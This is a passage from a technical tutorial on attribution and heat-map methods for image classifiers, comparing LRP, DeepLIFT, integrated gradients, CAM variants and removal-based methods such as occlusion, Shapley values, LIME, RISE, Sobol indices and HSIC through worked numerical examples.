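| Input | Contribution to A | Contribution to B | Relevance, $\epsilon = 0$ | Relevance, $\epsilon = 1$ | Relevance, positive contributions only |
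|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 28 | 18 | 12.6 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | −3 | −14 | −6 | 2.4 |
| Sum | 3 | 1 | 18 | 12 | 18 |

With $\epsilon = 0$, unit A multiplies each contribution by $12/3 = 4$ and unit B by $6/1 = 6$. Input 1 receives $4 \times 4 + 2 \times 6 = 28$, and the three relevances add up to 18, so the layer conserves the total. With $\epsilon = 1$, the multipliers fall to $12/4 = 3$ and $6/2 = 3$. This halves the multiplier for B, whose contributions nearly cancel, but reduces A's by only a quarter. The relevances now add up to 12 instead of 18, so a large $\epsilon$ breaks completeness.

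### Why the rules change with depth

The absolute values in the $\epsilon = 0$ column add up to 46, although the score being divided is only 18. When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the rule multiplies both by a large number. Over many convolutional layers, this effect can grow and produce the same speckle that appears in a gradient map.

The last column avoids this by ignoring negative contributions. Unit A then divides its 12 between inputs 1 and 3 in the ratio 4 to 1, and unit B divides its 6 equally between inputs 1 and 2. No value can exceed the total, so the map is less noisy, but the rule can misrepresent evidence against the class. The score here is $4A + 6B = 18$, and setting input 3 to zero raises it to 32. Input 3 was therefore lowering the score by 14, but the positive-only rule gives it +2.4.

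The positive-only rule is one setting of the alpha-beta rule, which divides positive and negative contributions separately and gives the two groups weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that add up to 1. Practitioners often combine rules to balance accurate tracking of positive and negative evidence against noise. For example, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* used the epsilon rule with $\epsilon = 1$ in the fully connected classification layer and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. Near the output, the epsilon rule keeps track of evidence for and against the class. In the convolutional layers, treating the two signs separately limits the noise that builds up as relevance passes through many layers.

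Evidence against a class occurs in practice. Ancona and colleagues found that removing pixels with negative shares could raise the score, as expected if those pixels had been suppressing it. A map that follows only positive contributions can't show such evidence. The meaning of a map made with several rules is also hard to state, because no single definition of a "share" covers all the layers.

### DeepLIFT

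DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues introduced in 2017, also works backwards through the layers, but it divides up differences from a baseline. The software runs the network on both the photograph and the baseline and records the value of every unit. In the backward pass, its Rescale rule replaces the derivative of each nonlinearity $f$ with the average slope between the two recorded values, $\bar{z}$ for the baseline and $z$ for the photograph:

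$$\frac{f(z) - f(\bar{z})}{z - \bar{z}}.$$

In the saturating network $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, the value entering the ReLU is 1 at the baseline and −1 at $x = 2$. The ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0, so the average slope is 0.5. The two minus signs in the formula cancel, and multiplying the slope by the distance of 2 gives 1. DeepLIFT takes one backward pass to give the same answer as integrated gradients.

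Average slopes don't combine across layers as derivatives do, and for this reason Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT lacks implementation invariance. They compare two small networks:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

The two networks always give the same output, which is 1 at $x_1 = 3$, $x_2 = 1$. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives $x_1$ a share of 1.5 and $x_2$ a share of −0.5 in both networks. The Rescale rule gives the same shares for $f$, but 2 and −1 for $g$. This difference comes only from where each network subtracts the 1.

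Sundararajan and colleagues make the same objection to LRP, but it doesn't apply to every version. On networks with ReLUs, the epsilon rule is equivalent to a familiar method that has implementation invariance.

### When the methods give the same map

Ancona and colleagues rewrote the epsilon rule and DeepLIFT as ordinary backpropagation with a different slope at each nonlinearity. DeepLIFT uses the average slope above, and the epsilon rule uses $f(z)/z$, the ratio of a unit's output to its input. In this form they could prove when the methods coincide:

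| Methods | Identical when |
|---|---|
| Epsilon rule and gradient times input | All nonlinearities are ReLUs and $\epsilon$ is negligible |
| Epsilon rule and DeepLIFT (Rescale rule, zero baseline) | The network has no additive biases, every nonlinearity gives 0 for an input of 0, and $\epsilon$ is negligible |
| Both of these, gradient times input, integrated gradients and hiding one input at a time (zero baseline) | The model is linear |

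The first result holds because a ReLU that is on outputs its input unchanged, so $f(z)/z$ is 1, the same as its derivative. In the worked layer, if the score is $4A + 6B$, its derivatives with respect to the three inputs are 14, 4 and −14. Multiplying these by the input values 2, 1 and 1 gives 28, 4 and −14, which match the relevances for $\epsilon = 0$. Applying the epsilon rule with a tiny constant throughout a ReLU network therefore gives practically the same result as gradient times input.

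In a ReLU network without biases, integrated gradients with a zero baseline also gives the same result as these methods. Doubling every pixel value in such a network doubles the score, so the gradient is the same all along the line from zero to the photograph, and its average equals the gradient at the photograph. The saturating toy network could flatten out only because its formula contains constants. Most image classifiers have biases, so the methods can give different results for them.

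With other nonlinearities, the epsilon rule can fail badly. A sigmoid outputs about 0.5 for an input near zero, so at $z = 0.01$ the ratio $f(z)/z$ is about 50, while the sigmoid's derivative never exceeds 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that the relevance concentrated on a few pixels in networks with sigmoid or softplus units.

They found no theorem that equates DeepLIFT with integrated gradients in general, but the two gave very similar results in most of their experiments, except on networks that multiply internal values together. For example, $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ outputs 1 at $x_1 = 2$, $x_2 = 1$. Their formulation of DeepLIFT assigns 1 to each input, for a total of 2, while integrated gradients assigns 0.75 to $x_1$ and 0.25 to $x_2$.

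### What a complete map leaves out

Completeness constrains only the sum over all pixels, but a user may want to know what a group of pixels contributed. Ancona and colleagues define a stricter property, sensitivity-$n$, which requires the shares of every group of $n$ inputs to add up to the drop in score from setting those inputs to zero together. When the group contains every input, this is completeness with a zero baseline.

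They proved that none of these methods satisfies the property for all group sizes unless the model behaves linearly. The product of two inputs, $x_1 x_2$, shows why. At $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, setting either input or both to zero lowers the product from 1 to 0. The property therefore requires each input's share to be 1, but it also requires the two shares to sum to 1. One number per pixel can't record that two parts of an image matter only together.

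To test how closely the methods approach the property, they drew 100 random groups of each size for each of about 1,000 samples per dataset and correlated the sum of each group's shares with the drop in score. Hiding one pixel at a time predicted the effect of small groups best. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and the epsilon rule were better suited to larger groups, where pixels interact. On Inception v3, the one large ImageNet network in the comparison, all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting whether a pixel raised or lowered the score. So the signs in a pixel-level map of a large network can be unreliable even when its total is exact.

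### Is integrated gradients the only correct division?

Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the good properties of their method single it out. They first claimed that only path methods, which add up gradients along some route from the baseline to the photograph, satisfy completeness, implementation invariance and two further axioms. Linearity requires the map of a weighted sum of two models to be the same weighted sum of their maps. The dummy axiom gives zero to any input that the function ignores. They then claimed that the straight line, which their method uses, is the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs with equal values equally. They acknowledged that averaging over several paths allows other methods, including Shapley values.

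Both steps had gaps. The first relied on a theorem from economics about sharing the cost of a project among its participants. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the theorem assumes costs never fall as demand rises and shares are never negative. But a class score can fall as a pixel brightens, and heat maps must allow negative shares. Without these assumptions, methods whose paths double back also satisfy the axioms, for instance by making a pixel brighter than in the photograph and then darkening it. Lerma and Lucas found the gap in the second step in 2021. They showed that a path can follow the straight line whenever the interchangeable inputs have equal values and bend otherwise.

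Lundstrom and colleagues closed the first gap with an extra axiom, non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, no input may have a negative share if the score never falls as inputs move from their baseline values towards the photograph. The only methods that satisfy it together with completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom are averages over paths on which no input ever reverses direction.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, then proved four ways to single out integrated gradients. Each adds a condition that a user could reasonably reject:

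1. Among methods that follow a single path without doubling back, it is the only one that treats interchangeable inputs equally and gives the same map after a change of units, such as from a 0–255 brightness scale to 0–1.
2. Among all baseline methods, it is the only one that combines linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity and indifference to units with proportionality. Under proportionality, if a score depends only on the sum of its inputs, each input's share must be proportional to its value (with a zero baseline).
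3. For smooth functions, it is the only one that combines completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom with symmetric monotonicity. Roughly, if one input raises the score at least as steeply as another everywhere between baseline and photograph, its share per unit of change must be at least as large. The proof extends to ReLU networks with a further condition.
4. For smooth functions, it is the only one that divides a product of powers according to the exponents and also gives consistent results when polynomials approximate a more complicated function.

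The fourth result shows where methods can disagree. For $x_1^3 x_2$ at $x_1 = x_2 = 2$ with a zero baseline, the score is 16. Integrated gradients assigns 12 to $x_1$ and 4 to $x_2$, because $x_1$ appears three times in the multiplication and $x_2$ once. Shapley values assign 8 to each, because the score is zero if either input is zero. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider it fairer to divide the score in proportion to the exponents, but concede that proportionality seems more natural for sharing costs than for explaining a model. They doubt that a single best attribution method exists, and expect other applications to require properties that integrated gradients lacks.

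The theorems single out one way to divide $F(x) - F(x')$ for a given baseline $x'$, but a radiologist still has to choose that baseline. If it is black, the black pixels in the fracture receive zero attribution.

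## Which areas of a deep layer support the class?

Integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation divide a class score among all 150,528 pixel values. Class activation methods stop at a late convolutional layer, where the photograph has become a grid of perhaps 7 by 7 cells, and show which cells support the class. Nearly all of them build the map $L^c$ as a weighted sum of the layer's feature maps:

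$$L^c = h\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

Here $A^k$ is feature map $k$, $\alpha_k^c$ is its weight for class $c$, and $h$ is usually a ReLU, which sets negative totals to zero. Suppose one feature map responds to muzzles and has a weight of 3 for "boxer", while another responds to whiskers and has a weight of −1. A cell where the muzzle map is 2 and the whisker map is 1 gets $3 \times 2 - 1 \times 1 = 5$. Software then enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph.

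The methods differ mainly in where the weights come from. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers on these methods and warns against treating their maps as interchangeable, because each method measures something different.

### Weights from the classifier

The original method, class activation mapping (CAM), comes from Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. It works on networks that average each feature map into a single number and compute the class score as a weighted sum of these averages. If $w_k^c$ are the classifier's weights and $Z$ is the number of cells, the score without its constant bias is

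$$S^c = \sum_k w_k^c \,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k w_k^c A_{ij}^k\Big).$$

The sum in brackets is the CAM value of cell $(i,j)$. CAM uses the classifier's own weights and doesn't clip negative values, so the average over the cells equals the class score. CAM therefore satisfies completeness at the level of cells, with a layer of zeros as the baseline.

CAM's calculation is exact only for the last step of the network. The features in a cell of the deep layer depend on a much larger area of the photograph than the square the cell covers in the heat map. CAM therefore shows where the supporting features are in the layer, but only roughly which pixels produced them.

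Many networks of the time had no such averaging step. Zhou and colleagues removed the final layers of AlexNet, VGGnet and GoogLeNet, added a convolutional layer and average pooling, and trained the networks further. This usually lowered classification accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points. The resulting map explains the altered network, so it is of little help in understanding the original.

### Weights from average gradients

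Grad-CAM needs no special architecture. It computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of a feature map and uses the average as the weight:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}.$$

Apart from the factor $1/Z$, this is the rate at which the score $y^c$ changes as the feature increases by the same amount in every cell. In a network that ends in average pooling and one linear layer, the gradient is the same in every cell of a feature map and proportional to the classifier's weight, so Grad-CAM produces the same picture as CAM. Grad-CAM also works for other outputs, such as a word in a caption.

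*Grad-CAM* sets negative values in the map to zero because they probably belong to other classes in the image. Without this clipping, the error rate for locating ImageNet objects with a single guess rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. Clipping therefore helps locate objects, but it also discards evidence against the class. Reversing the sign of the gradients before averaging them produces a separate map of this evidence, which could show the cat as a reason against "boxer".

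Even a coarse map can expose a bad shortcut. In the same paper, researchers trained VGG-16 to distinguish doctors from nurses on search-engine images in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles. After they added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

However, a map can clearly highlight an object even when the model gives its class almost no probability. *Grad-CAM* also added an invisible disturbance to a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat, which made VGG-16 assign more than 99.99% probability to "airliner". The probability of "boxer" fell from 0.40 to about $10^{-20}$, yet the boxer map still highlighted the dog. The paper counts this as robustness, but a user who saw only the map couldn't tell that the probability was so low.

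### When averaging misplaces the evidence

A network without average pooling can weight the same feature differently at each position. For example, a small network might have two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells and one linear layer, without a bias, that gives each of the eight values its own weight. These weights are the gradients of the class score with respect to the eight values.

| Cell | Map 1: value | Map 1: gradient | Map 2: value | Map 2: gradient | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
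|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 2 | 5 | 1 | −2 | 5 | 8 |
| Top right | 3 | −2 | 1 | 2 | 7 | −4 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gradients average 2 for map 1 and 1 for map 2. Grad-CAM therefore gives the top-right cell $2 \times 3 + 1 \times 1 = 7$, the highest value in the grid. But the cell actually contributes $-2 \times 3 + 2 \times 1 = -4$ to the score. Setting both of its values to zero would raise the score from 12 to 16.

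Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, object to Grad-CAM for this reason. Once a feature map has a single weight, its part of the heat map can only copy the pattern of the feature map or invert it. Any change of sign from one position to another disappears, so Grad-CAM can highlight places the model did not use. Their alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each value by its own gradient before summing over the feature maps:

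$$L_{ij}^c = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}\, A_{ij}^k.$$

This is gradient times input, applied to a deep layer instead of the pixels. In the example, the four values add up to the score of 12. Draelos and Carin prove that for any convolutional network ending in one fully connected layer, HiResCAM at the last convolutional layer shows exactly how much each cell raised or lowered the score, apart from the bias.

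The objection applies less widely than the paper's title suggests. ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets end in average pooling and one linear layer, so their Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps are identical at the last convolutional layer. The maps can differ in VGG-16, which ends in several fully connected layers, and at earlier layers of any network, but neither method comes with a guarantee in those cases. To compare the methods where the proof applies, Draelos and Carin built variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without average pooling.

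They measured how far each map lay from "the locations the model used" and found a distance of zero for HiResCAM in every class. This was guaranteed because, for these networks, the products that HiResCAM displays also define the locations used. The visual comparison was more informative. Online workers compared 250 pairs and, for most classes, judged the Grad-CAM highlights bigger, smoother and more focused on the labelled object. Grad-CAM maps also overlapped slightly better with outlines of the objects (31.8% against 29.1% on the ResNet variant).

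Draelos and Carin don't see this as an advantage of Grad-CAM, since a model may recognise a boat by the water around it. They show two chest scans in which Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and body wall for lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. A doctor who saw the Grad-CAM maps might have rejected the model for relying on areas outside the lungs, which it may not have done.

### Positive gradients only

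Grad-CAM++ aims to do better on images with several objects of the same class. As Eshghi and colleagues describe it, the method replaces the plain average with a weighted combination of the positive derivatives:

$$\alpha_k^c = \sum_{i,j} g_{ij}^{kc}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}\right),$$

where the factors $g_{ij}^{kc}$ depend on higher-order derivatives. A feature can now get a large weight because it supports the class in one part of the image, even if it would count against the class elsewhere. But each feature map still has only one weight. In the worked example, any method that gives both feature maps a single positive weight will rank the top-right cell above the top-left one, because map 1 is stronger there and map 2 is equal.

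LayerCAM gives each cell its own weight, as HiResCAM does, but replaces negative gradients with zero. Its values in the example are 10, 2, 8 and 0. The top-right cell gets 2 from map 2, even though map 1 has a larger negative contribution there. A bright LayerCAM cell therefore contains something that supports the class, but the cell as a whole may still lower the score.

Other variants take their weights from the decomposition methods. Integrated Grad-CAM adds up Grad-CAM-style scores along a path, which reduces the effect of saturation. Relevance-CAM uses layer-wise relevance propagation, and LIFT-CAM uses DeepLIFT to approximate the Shapley value of each feature map. Eshghi and colleagues note that these methods also depend on the choices behind their weights, such as a baseline or a propagation rule.

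### Weights without gradients

Score-CAM obtains its weights by running the model on masked copies of the photograph. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, write the weight of feature map $k$ as

$$\alpha_k^c = f(x \circ H_k)^c - f(x_b)^c.$$

$H_k$ is the feature map enlarged to the size of the photograph $x$, and $x_b$ is a baseline image, by default all zeros. Multiplying $x$ by $H_k$ keeps the areas where the feature is active and darkens the rest. The weight is the class score $f$ of this masked photograph minus the score of the baseline.

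A large Score-CAM weight means that the model can recognise the class from the areas where a feature is active, whether or not the classifier relies on that feature. Two features that are active in exactly the same places get the same weight, even if one raises the boxer score and the other lowers it. Score-CAM is also far slower than Grad-CAM because it runs the model once for every feature map.

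Ablation-CAM sets one feature map at a time to zero and uses the drop in the class score as that map's weight, which measures how the network uses the feature. In the worked example, the score drops by 4 without map 1 and by 8 without map 2, so the cells get 16, 20, 16 and 0. The top-right cell is again the brightest. Avoiding gradients doesn't fix this problem, because it comes from using one weight for a whole feature map.

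ReciproCAM perturbs the layer position by position instead of feature by feature. In the example, removing one cell from both feature maps lowers the score by 8, −4, 8 or 0, the same values HiResCAM gives. With more layers above, the effect of removing a cell would also depend on what the other cells contain. ReciproCAM takes much less compute than Score-CAM because it needs about one partial run per cell rather than one full run per feature map.

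Eigen-CAM uses neither gradients nor class scores. It displays the principal component of the layer's features, which is the combination of feature maps that captures the largest part of their activity. The weights are the same for every class, so the photograph of the dog and the cat has only one Eigen-CAM map. Bright areas show what dominates the layer, which may not be what supports "boxer". The map therefore can't explain the prediction, though Eshghi and colleagues count it as an advantage that the map doesn't depend on the prediction being correct. GFR-CAM, a later method, extracts several independent components, so a second object can appear in its own map.

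### Which layer, and how fine a grid

On a photograph 224 pixels wide, each cell of a 7 by 7 map covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels, so the smooth edges in the finished picture do not show where the evidence ends. Zhou and colleagues compared GoogLeNet, whose last grid is 7 by 7, with a shortened version whose last grid is 14 by 14. The shortened version had a lower error rate for locating objects with five guesses (43.00%, against 49.34%), even though it was worse at naming them. A 14 by 14 grid can still be too coarse for thin objects. *Grad-CAM* suggests that this is why a segmentation system trained with its maps missed the bicycles in one image.

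Earlier layers have finer grids, but they detect local features such as edges and textures. When *Grad-CAM* drew "tiger cat" maps at successively shallower layers of VGG-16 and AlexNet, the maps located the cat less and less well. This is probably partly because the method gives each feature map a single weight. An edge feature responds to the cat, the dog and the sofa alike, so one weight will highlight or suppress all their edges together. In a 200-layer ResNet, the maps changed little between most neighbouring layers but more where the network reduced the size of its feature maps. Because the map depends on the layer, a Grad-CAM map should be reported with the name of its layer.

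LayerCAM weights each cell separately, which makes earlier layers more useful, and it can combine their detail with the class information in deeper layers. Augmented Grad-CAM merges coarse maps from transformed copies of the same image into a finer one. F-CAM trains a decoder to produce a full-resolution map. S2C trains the classifier using segments from the Segment Anything Model, a separate image-segmentation network. Eshghi and colleagues caution that a map made with such outside components partly reflects those components, and that a finer map may only show the wrong evidence in more detail.

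### Why this class and not a similar one?

Finer-CAM changes the score under explanation and can keep Grad-CAM's weight rule. Zhang and colleagues noticed that a Grad-CAM map for the blue grosbeak, a bird, was nearly identical to the map of the same photograph for the grandala, a similar species. Both species have blue bodies, so the body raises both scores and dominates both maps. The wings, whose colour differs, barely stand out. Finer-CAM therefore explains the difference between the logit of the target class $c$ and that of a similar class $d$:

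$$y^c - \gamma y^d, \qquad \text{which gives the weights} \qquad \alpha_k^c - \gamma\,\alpha_k^d.$$

The factor $\gamma$ sets how strong the comparison is. Suppose the body feature has a weight of 5 for both species, and the wing feature has a weight of 2 for the grosbeak and 0 for the grandala. With $\gamma = 0$, Finer-CAM is ordinary Grad-CAM and the weights are 5 and 2. With the default of 0.6, both weights are 2, and with $\gamma = 1$ only the wing feature remains. The method needs no photograph of a grandala, because the classifier already computes a score for that class. By default, Finer-CAM averages the comparisons with the three most similar classes.

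Subtracting two finished Grad-CAM maps would give a different, noisier result, because Grad-CAM has already set the negative values in each map to zero. At $\gamma = 1$, the comparison also cancels any quantity added to every logit, which is the ambiguity Srinivas and Fleuret described. At the default setting, 40% of that quantity remains.

The highlighted area can change depending on which species the bird is compared with. For a photograph of an Andean siskin, Grad-CAM highlighted the yellow neck and chest. When the siskin was compared with each of three other birds that also have yellow parts, the highlight moved to the wing, the head or the back, depending on the bird. The three comparison maps can all be correct because each concerns a different pair of species.

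Zhang and colleagues tested Finer-CAM on classifiers that they trained on top of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The deletion score hardly changed, from 0.079 to 0.076 on a dataset of 525 bird species and not at all on CUB-200, another bird dataset. They argue that this test ignores similar classes, so they propose another, which removes the 5% of pixels that are brightest in the heat map and measures how much more probability the target class loses than the most similar class. On the 525 species, this relative drop rose from 0.174 with Grad-CAM to 0.192 with Finer-CAM. The measure favours a method built to separate the same two classes, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that comparing only with the most similar class directly optimises it.

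Eshghi and colleagues also credit Finer-CAM with better localisation on birds and cars. The original figures support this, though the gain on cars was small. The share of the Grad-CAM map that fell inside the box around the object rose from 0.582 to 0.629 on CUB-200 and from 0.561 to 0.565 on cars. The results also depend on the comparison class. When the fourth-ranked class was the only reference, the relative drop on the 525 bird species was 0.174, the same as without any comparison.

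## What happens to the score when parts of the image are hidden?

A user can test whether a classifier needs to see a boxer's muzzle to recognise the breed by covering the muzzle and running the classifier again. This needs no gradients or feature maps, so it also works on a model that a company offers only through a web interface. Removal methods turn the changes in score directly into a heat map. Score-CAM also runs the model on masked photographs, but only to find weights for feature maps.

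*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that 26 explanation methods, for images and other data, differ in just three choices: how they remove part of the input, which model output they measure, and how they summarise the results. The choices are independent, so a user can combine one method's way of removing input with another's way of summarising the results.

Let $D$ be the set of all parts of the photograph, $S$ the parts that stay visible, and $u(S)$ the model's output when something else replaces the rest. With $d$ parts there are $2^d$ possible sets $S$. A 7 by 7 grid of patches has more than 500 trillion, and the heat map has to summarize the model's outputs for all of them in 49 numbers.

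As with gradients, the map depends on whether the method uses the logit or the probability. Suppose the photograph of the dog and the cat gets a probability of 0.6 for "boxer", 0.3 for "tiger cat" and 0.1 for everything else, and hiding the cat brings the tiger-cat probability down to almost zero without changing the other logits. A map of the boxer logit then gives the cat a value of zero. But the boxer probability rises to $0.6/0.7 \approx 0.86$, so a map of the probability gives the cat about −0.26. Some methods use the model's error instead. If the model mistakes the boxer for a mastiff, a part that supports "mastiff" gets a positive value in a map of the mastiff score and a negative one in a map of how correct the prediction is.

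### One part at a time

Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. This method, occlusion, gives part $i$ the value

$$a_i = u(D) - u(D \setminus \{i\}),$$

which is how far the score falls when that part alone disappears.

In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. The most probable label was "pomeranian" for almost every position of the square, but it became "tennis ball" when the face was covered and the ball was visible. In a photograph of a car, the most active feature map responded to text on the bodywork, although the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel, so a strongly active feature may not be the one that decides the class. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network was locating objects rather than relying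 on their surroundings, but they showed only three photographs.

Occlusion fails when the same evidence appears twice. Suppose a photograph shows two boxer dogs, one on each side, and the score is 1 if at least one is visible and 0 if neither is. Hiding either dog alone leaves the score at 1, so both get a value of 0, although the model relies on nothing else. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem within a single face, where hiding just one eye or just the mouth may barely change the score but hiding them together may change it a lot. A larger square can cover neighbouring features together, but not two dogs at opposite edges of the picture.

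When the score depends on two parts both being present, as with the product $x_1 x_2$, occlusion gives each part the whole score of 1, so the values add up to 2.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value considers every combination of the other parts:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big(u(S \cup \{i\}) - u(S)\big).$$

If a user starts with everything hidden and reveals the parts one by one, the Shapley value $\phi_i$ is the rise in the score when part $i$ appears, averaged over all possible orders. In the photograph of the two boxers, whichever dog appears first raises the score from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each dog comes first in half of the orders, so each gets ½. Shapley values always add up to $u(D) - u(\emptyset)$, so they satisfy completeness.

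Covert and colleagues argue that Shapley values provide the most complete summary, because they divide the whole score and account for how the parts act together. But the values don't show what kind of interaction occurred. If the model needs both dogs, the second to appear gets all the credit, so each dog again averages ½. The map is the same whether the model needs both dogs or only one of them.

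### LIME and KernelSHAP

LIME divides the photograph into superpixels, hides random combinations of them behind a default colour such as grey, and fits a linear model to the scores:

$$\min_{b}\; \Omega(b) + \sum_{S} \pi(S)\,\big(u(S) - \hat{u}(S)\big)^2, \qquad \hat{u}(S) = b_0 + \sum_{i \in S} b_i.$$

$\hat{u}(S)$ is the linear model's estimate of the score, and the coefficient $b_i$ is the amount superpixel $i$ adds to that estimate. The function $\pi$ sets the weight of each masked copy. The penalty $\Omega$ often pushes small coefficients to zero, so the map highlights only a few superpixels.

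A linear model can fit badly. With equal weights and no penalty, the best fit for the two boxers is $b_0 = 0.25$ and $b_1 = b_2 = 0.5$. It predicts 0.25 with both dogs hidden, 0.75 with one visible and 1.25 with both visible, but the true scores are 0, 1 and 1. Every prediction is off by 0.25. The heat map shows only the two coefficients, so a user also needs the size of the errors to judge the fit.

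Covert and colleagues prove that, without a penalty, the weights determine which quantity LIME computes. If only the full photograph and the copies with one part hidden count, the coefficients are the occlusion values. If all the copies count equally, the coefficients are Banzhaf values, another quantity from game theory. A Banzhaf value is the average change from revealing a part, with every combination of the other parts counted equally. KernelSHAP uses the weights that produce Shapley values:

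$$\pi(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}.$$

With four superpixels, a copy with one or three visible has a weight of 0.25, and a copy with two visible has a weight of 0.125. The formula gives infinite weight to the copies with all or none visible, so the linear model must match the scores of those two copies exactly. In practice, both LIME and KernelSHAP fit their models to a sample of the masked copies, so KernelSHAP only approximates the Shapley values.

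### RISE

RISE also uses random masks, but it averages them instead of fitting a model. Sakowicz (2022), in *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, sets out the steps:

1. Draw a coarse grid and make each cell visible with probability $p$.
2. Enlarge the grid smoothly to slightly more than the size of the photograph, then crop it with a random shift.
3. Multiply the photograph by this mask and run the model.
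4. Repeat with $N$ masks and average them, weighting each by its score.

For a pixel $\lambda$, the result is

$$A(\lambda) = \frac{1}{Np}\sum_{n=1}^{N} f(x \odot M_n)\, M_n(\lambda),$$

where $M_n$ is the $n$-th mask and $f$ the model's score. With hard-edged masks and a large enough $N$, this is the average score of the copies in which the pixel was visible.

A high RISE value is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the rest of the map. It is not a change in score. If each dog and a patch of sofa are visible in half of the masks, both dogs get 1. The sofa gets 0.75, the average score over all the masks, although it has no effect on the score.

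Covert and colleagues point out that RISE resembles the Banzhaf value but ignores the copies in which the part was hidden. At $p = 0.5$, the two methods still rank the parts identically if there are enough masks, because subtracting the average score over all masks from a part's RISE value leaves half of its Banzhaf value.

### Shares of variance

Fel and colleagues use Sobol indices, which researchers in physics and economics have long used to find the inputs that cause most of the variation in a system's output. Their masks can dim a cell partially as well as hide it. Each cell gets a random value $M_i$ between 0 and 1, which mixes the photograph with a baseline colour. The values come from quasi-Monte Carlo sequences, which cover the possible masks more evenly than ordinary random draws. Each cell then has two indices:

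$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[f \mid M_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}, \qquad S_{T_i} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(f \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(f)},$$

where $M_{\sim i}$ stands for the values of all the other cells. The first-order index $S_i$ is the share of the score's variance that comes from cell $i$ alone. The total index $S_{T_i}$ also includes the variance that cell $i$ causes jointly with other cells.

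If the masks show or hide each of the two boxers with equal probability, each dog has a first-order index of ⅓ and a total index of ⅔. The two indices differ because the effect of one dog depends on whether the other is visible. The total indices add up to more than 1 because both include the joint share, so a map of total indices doesn't divide up the score.

### Dependence between a patch and the score

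Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022), in *Making Sense of Dependence*, make each cell visible in about half of the masks and measure how strongly its state is related to the score. They use the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which they estimate from $N$ masks as

$$\mathrm{HSIC}_i = \frac{1}{(N-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(K_i H L H).$$

The matrix $K_i$ records, for every pair of masks, whether cell $i$ was in the same state in both. $L$ records how similar the two scores were, and $H$ subtracts the averages. With these masks, HSIC is proportional to the squared distance between the distribution of scores with the cell visible and the distribution with it hidden.

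HSIC can detect effects that don't change the average score. Suppose the boxer score is always 0.5 when the ear is visible, but is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8 when the ear is hidden. The mean is 0.5 in both cases, so the ear's first-order Sobol index is zero, but its HSIC is positive.

HSIC for a single cell can still miss an interaction. If the score is 1 when exactly one of two cells is visible and 0 otherwise, knowing whether one cell is visible doesn't help predict the score. Both cells get an HSIC of zero, although each has a total Sobol index of 1. Novello and colleagues therefore also compute the HSIC of pairs and subtract each cell's individual HSIC. They give a puma's whiskers as an example of an area that can matter only in combination with others.

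Sobol indices and HSIC have no sign, so a cell that lowers the boxer score can get the same value as one that raises it. A bright area in either map could therefore cover the cat.

The table compares the methods in two cases, one where either of two patches is enough for a score of 1 and one where both are needed. The masks show or hide each patch with equal probability, LIME uses equal weights and no penalty, and HSIC compares scores with a Gaussian kernel of width 1.

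| Method | Value of each patch if either is enough | Value of each patch if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ |
| LIME | ½ | ½ |
| RISE | 1 | ½ |
| Sobol, first-order and total | ⅓ and ⅔ | ⅓ and ⅔ |
| HSIC | 0.025 | 0.025 |

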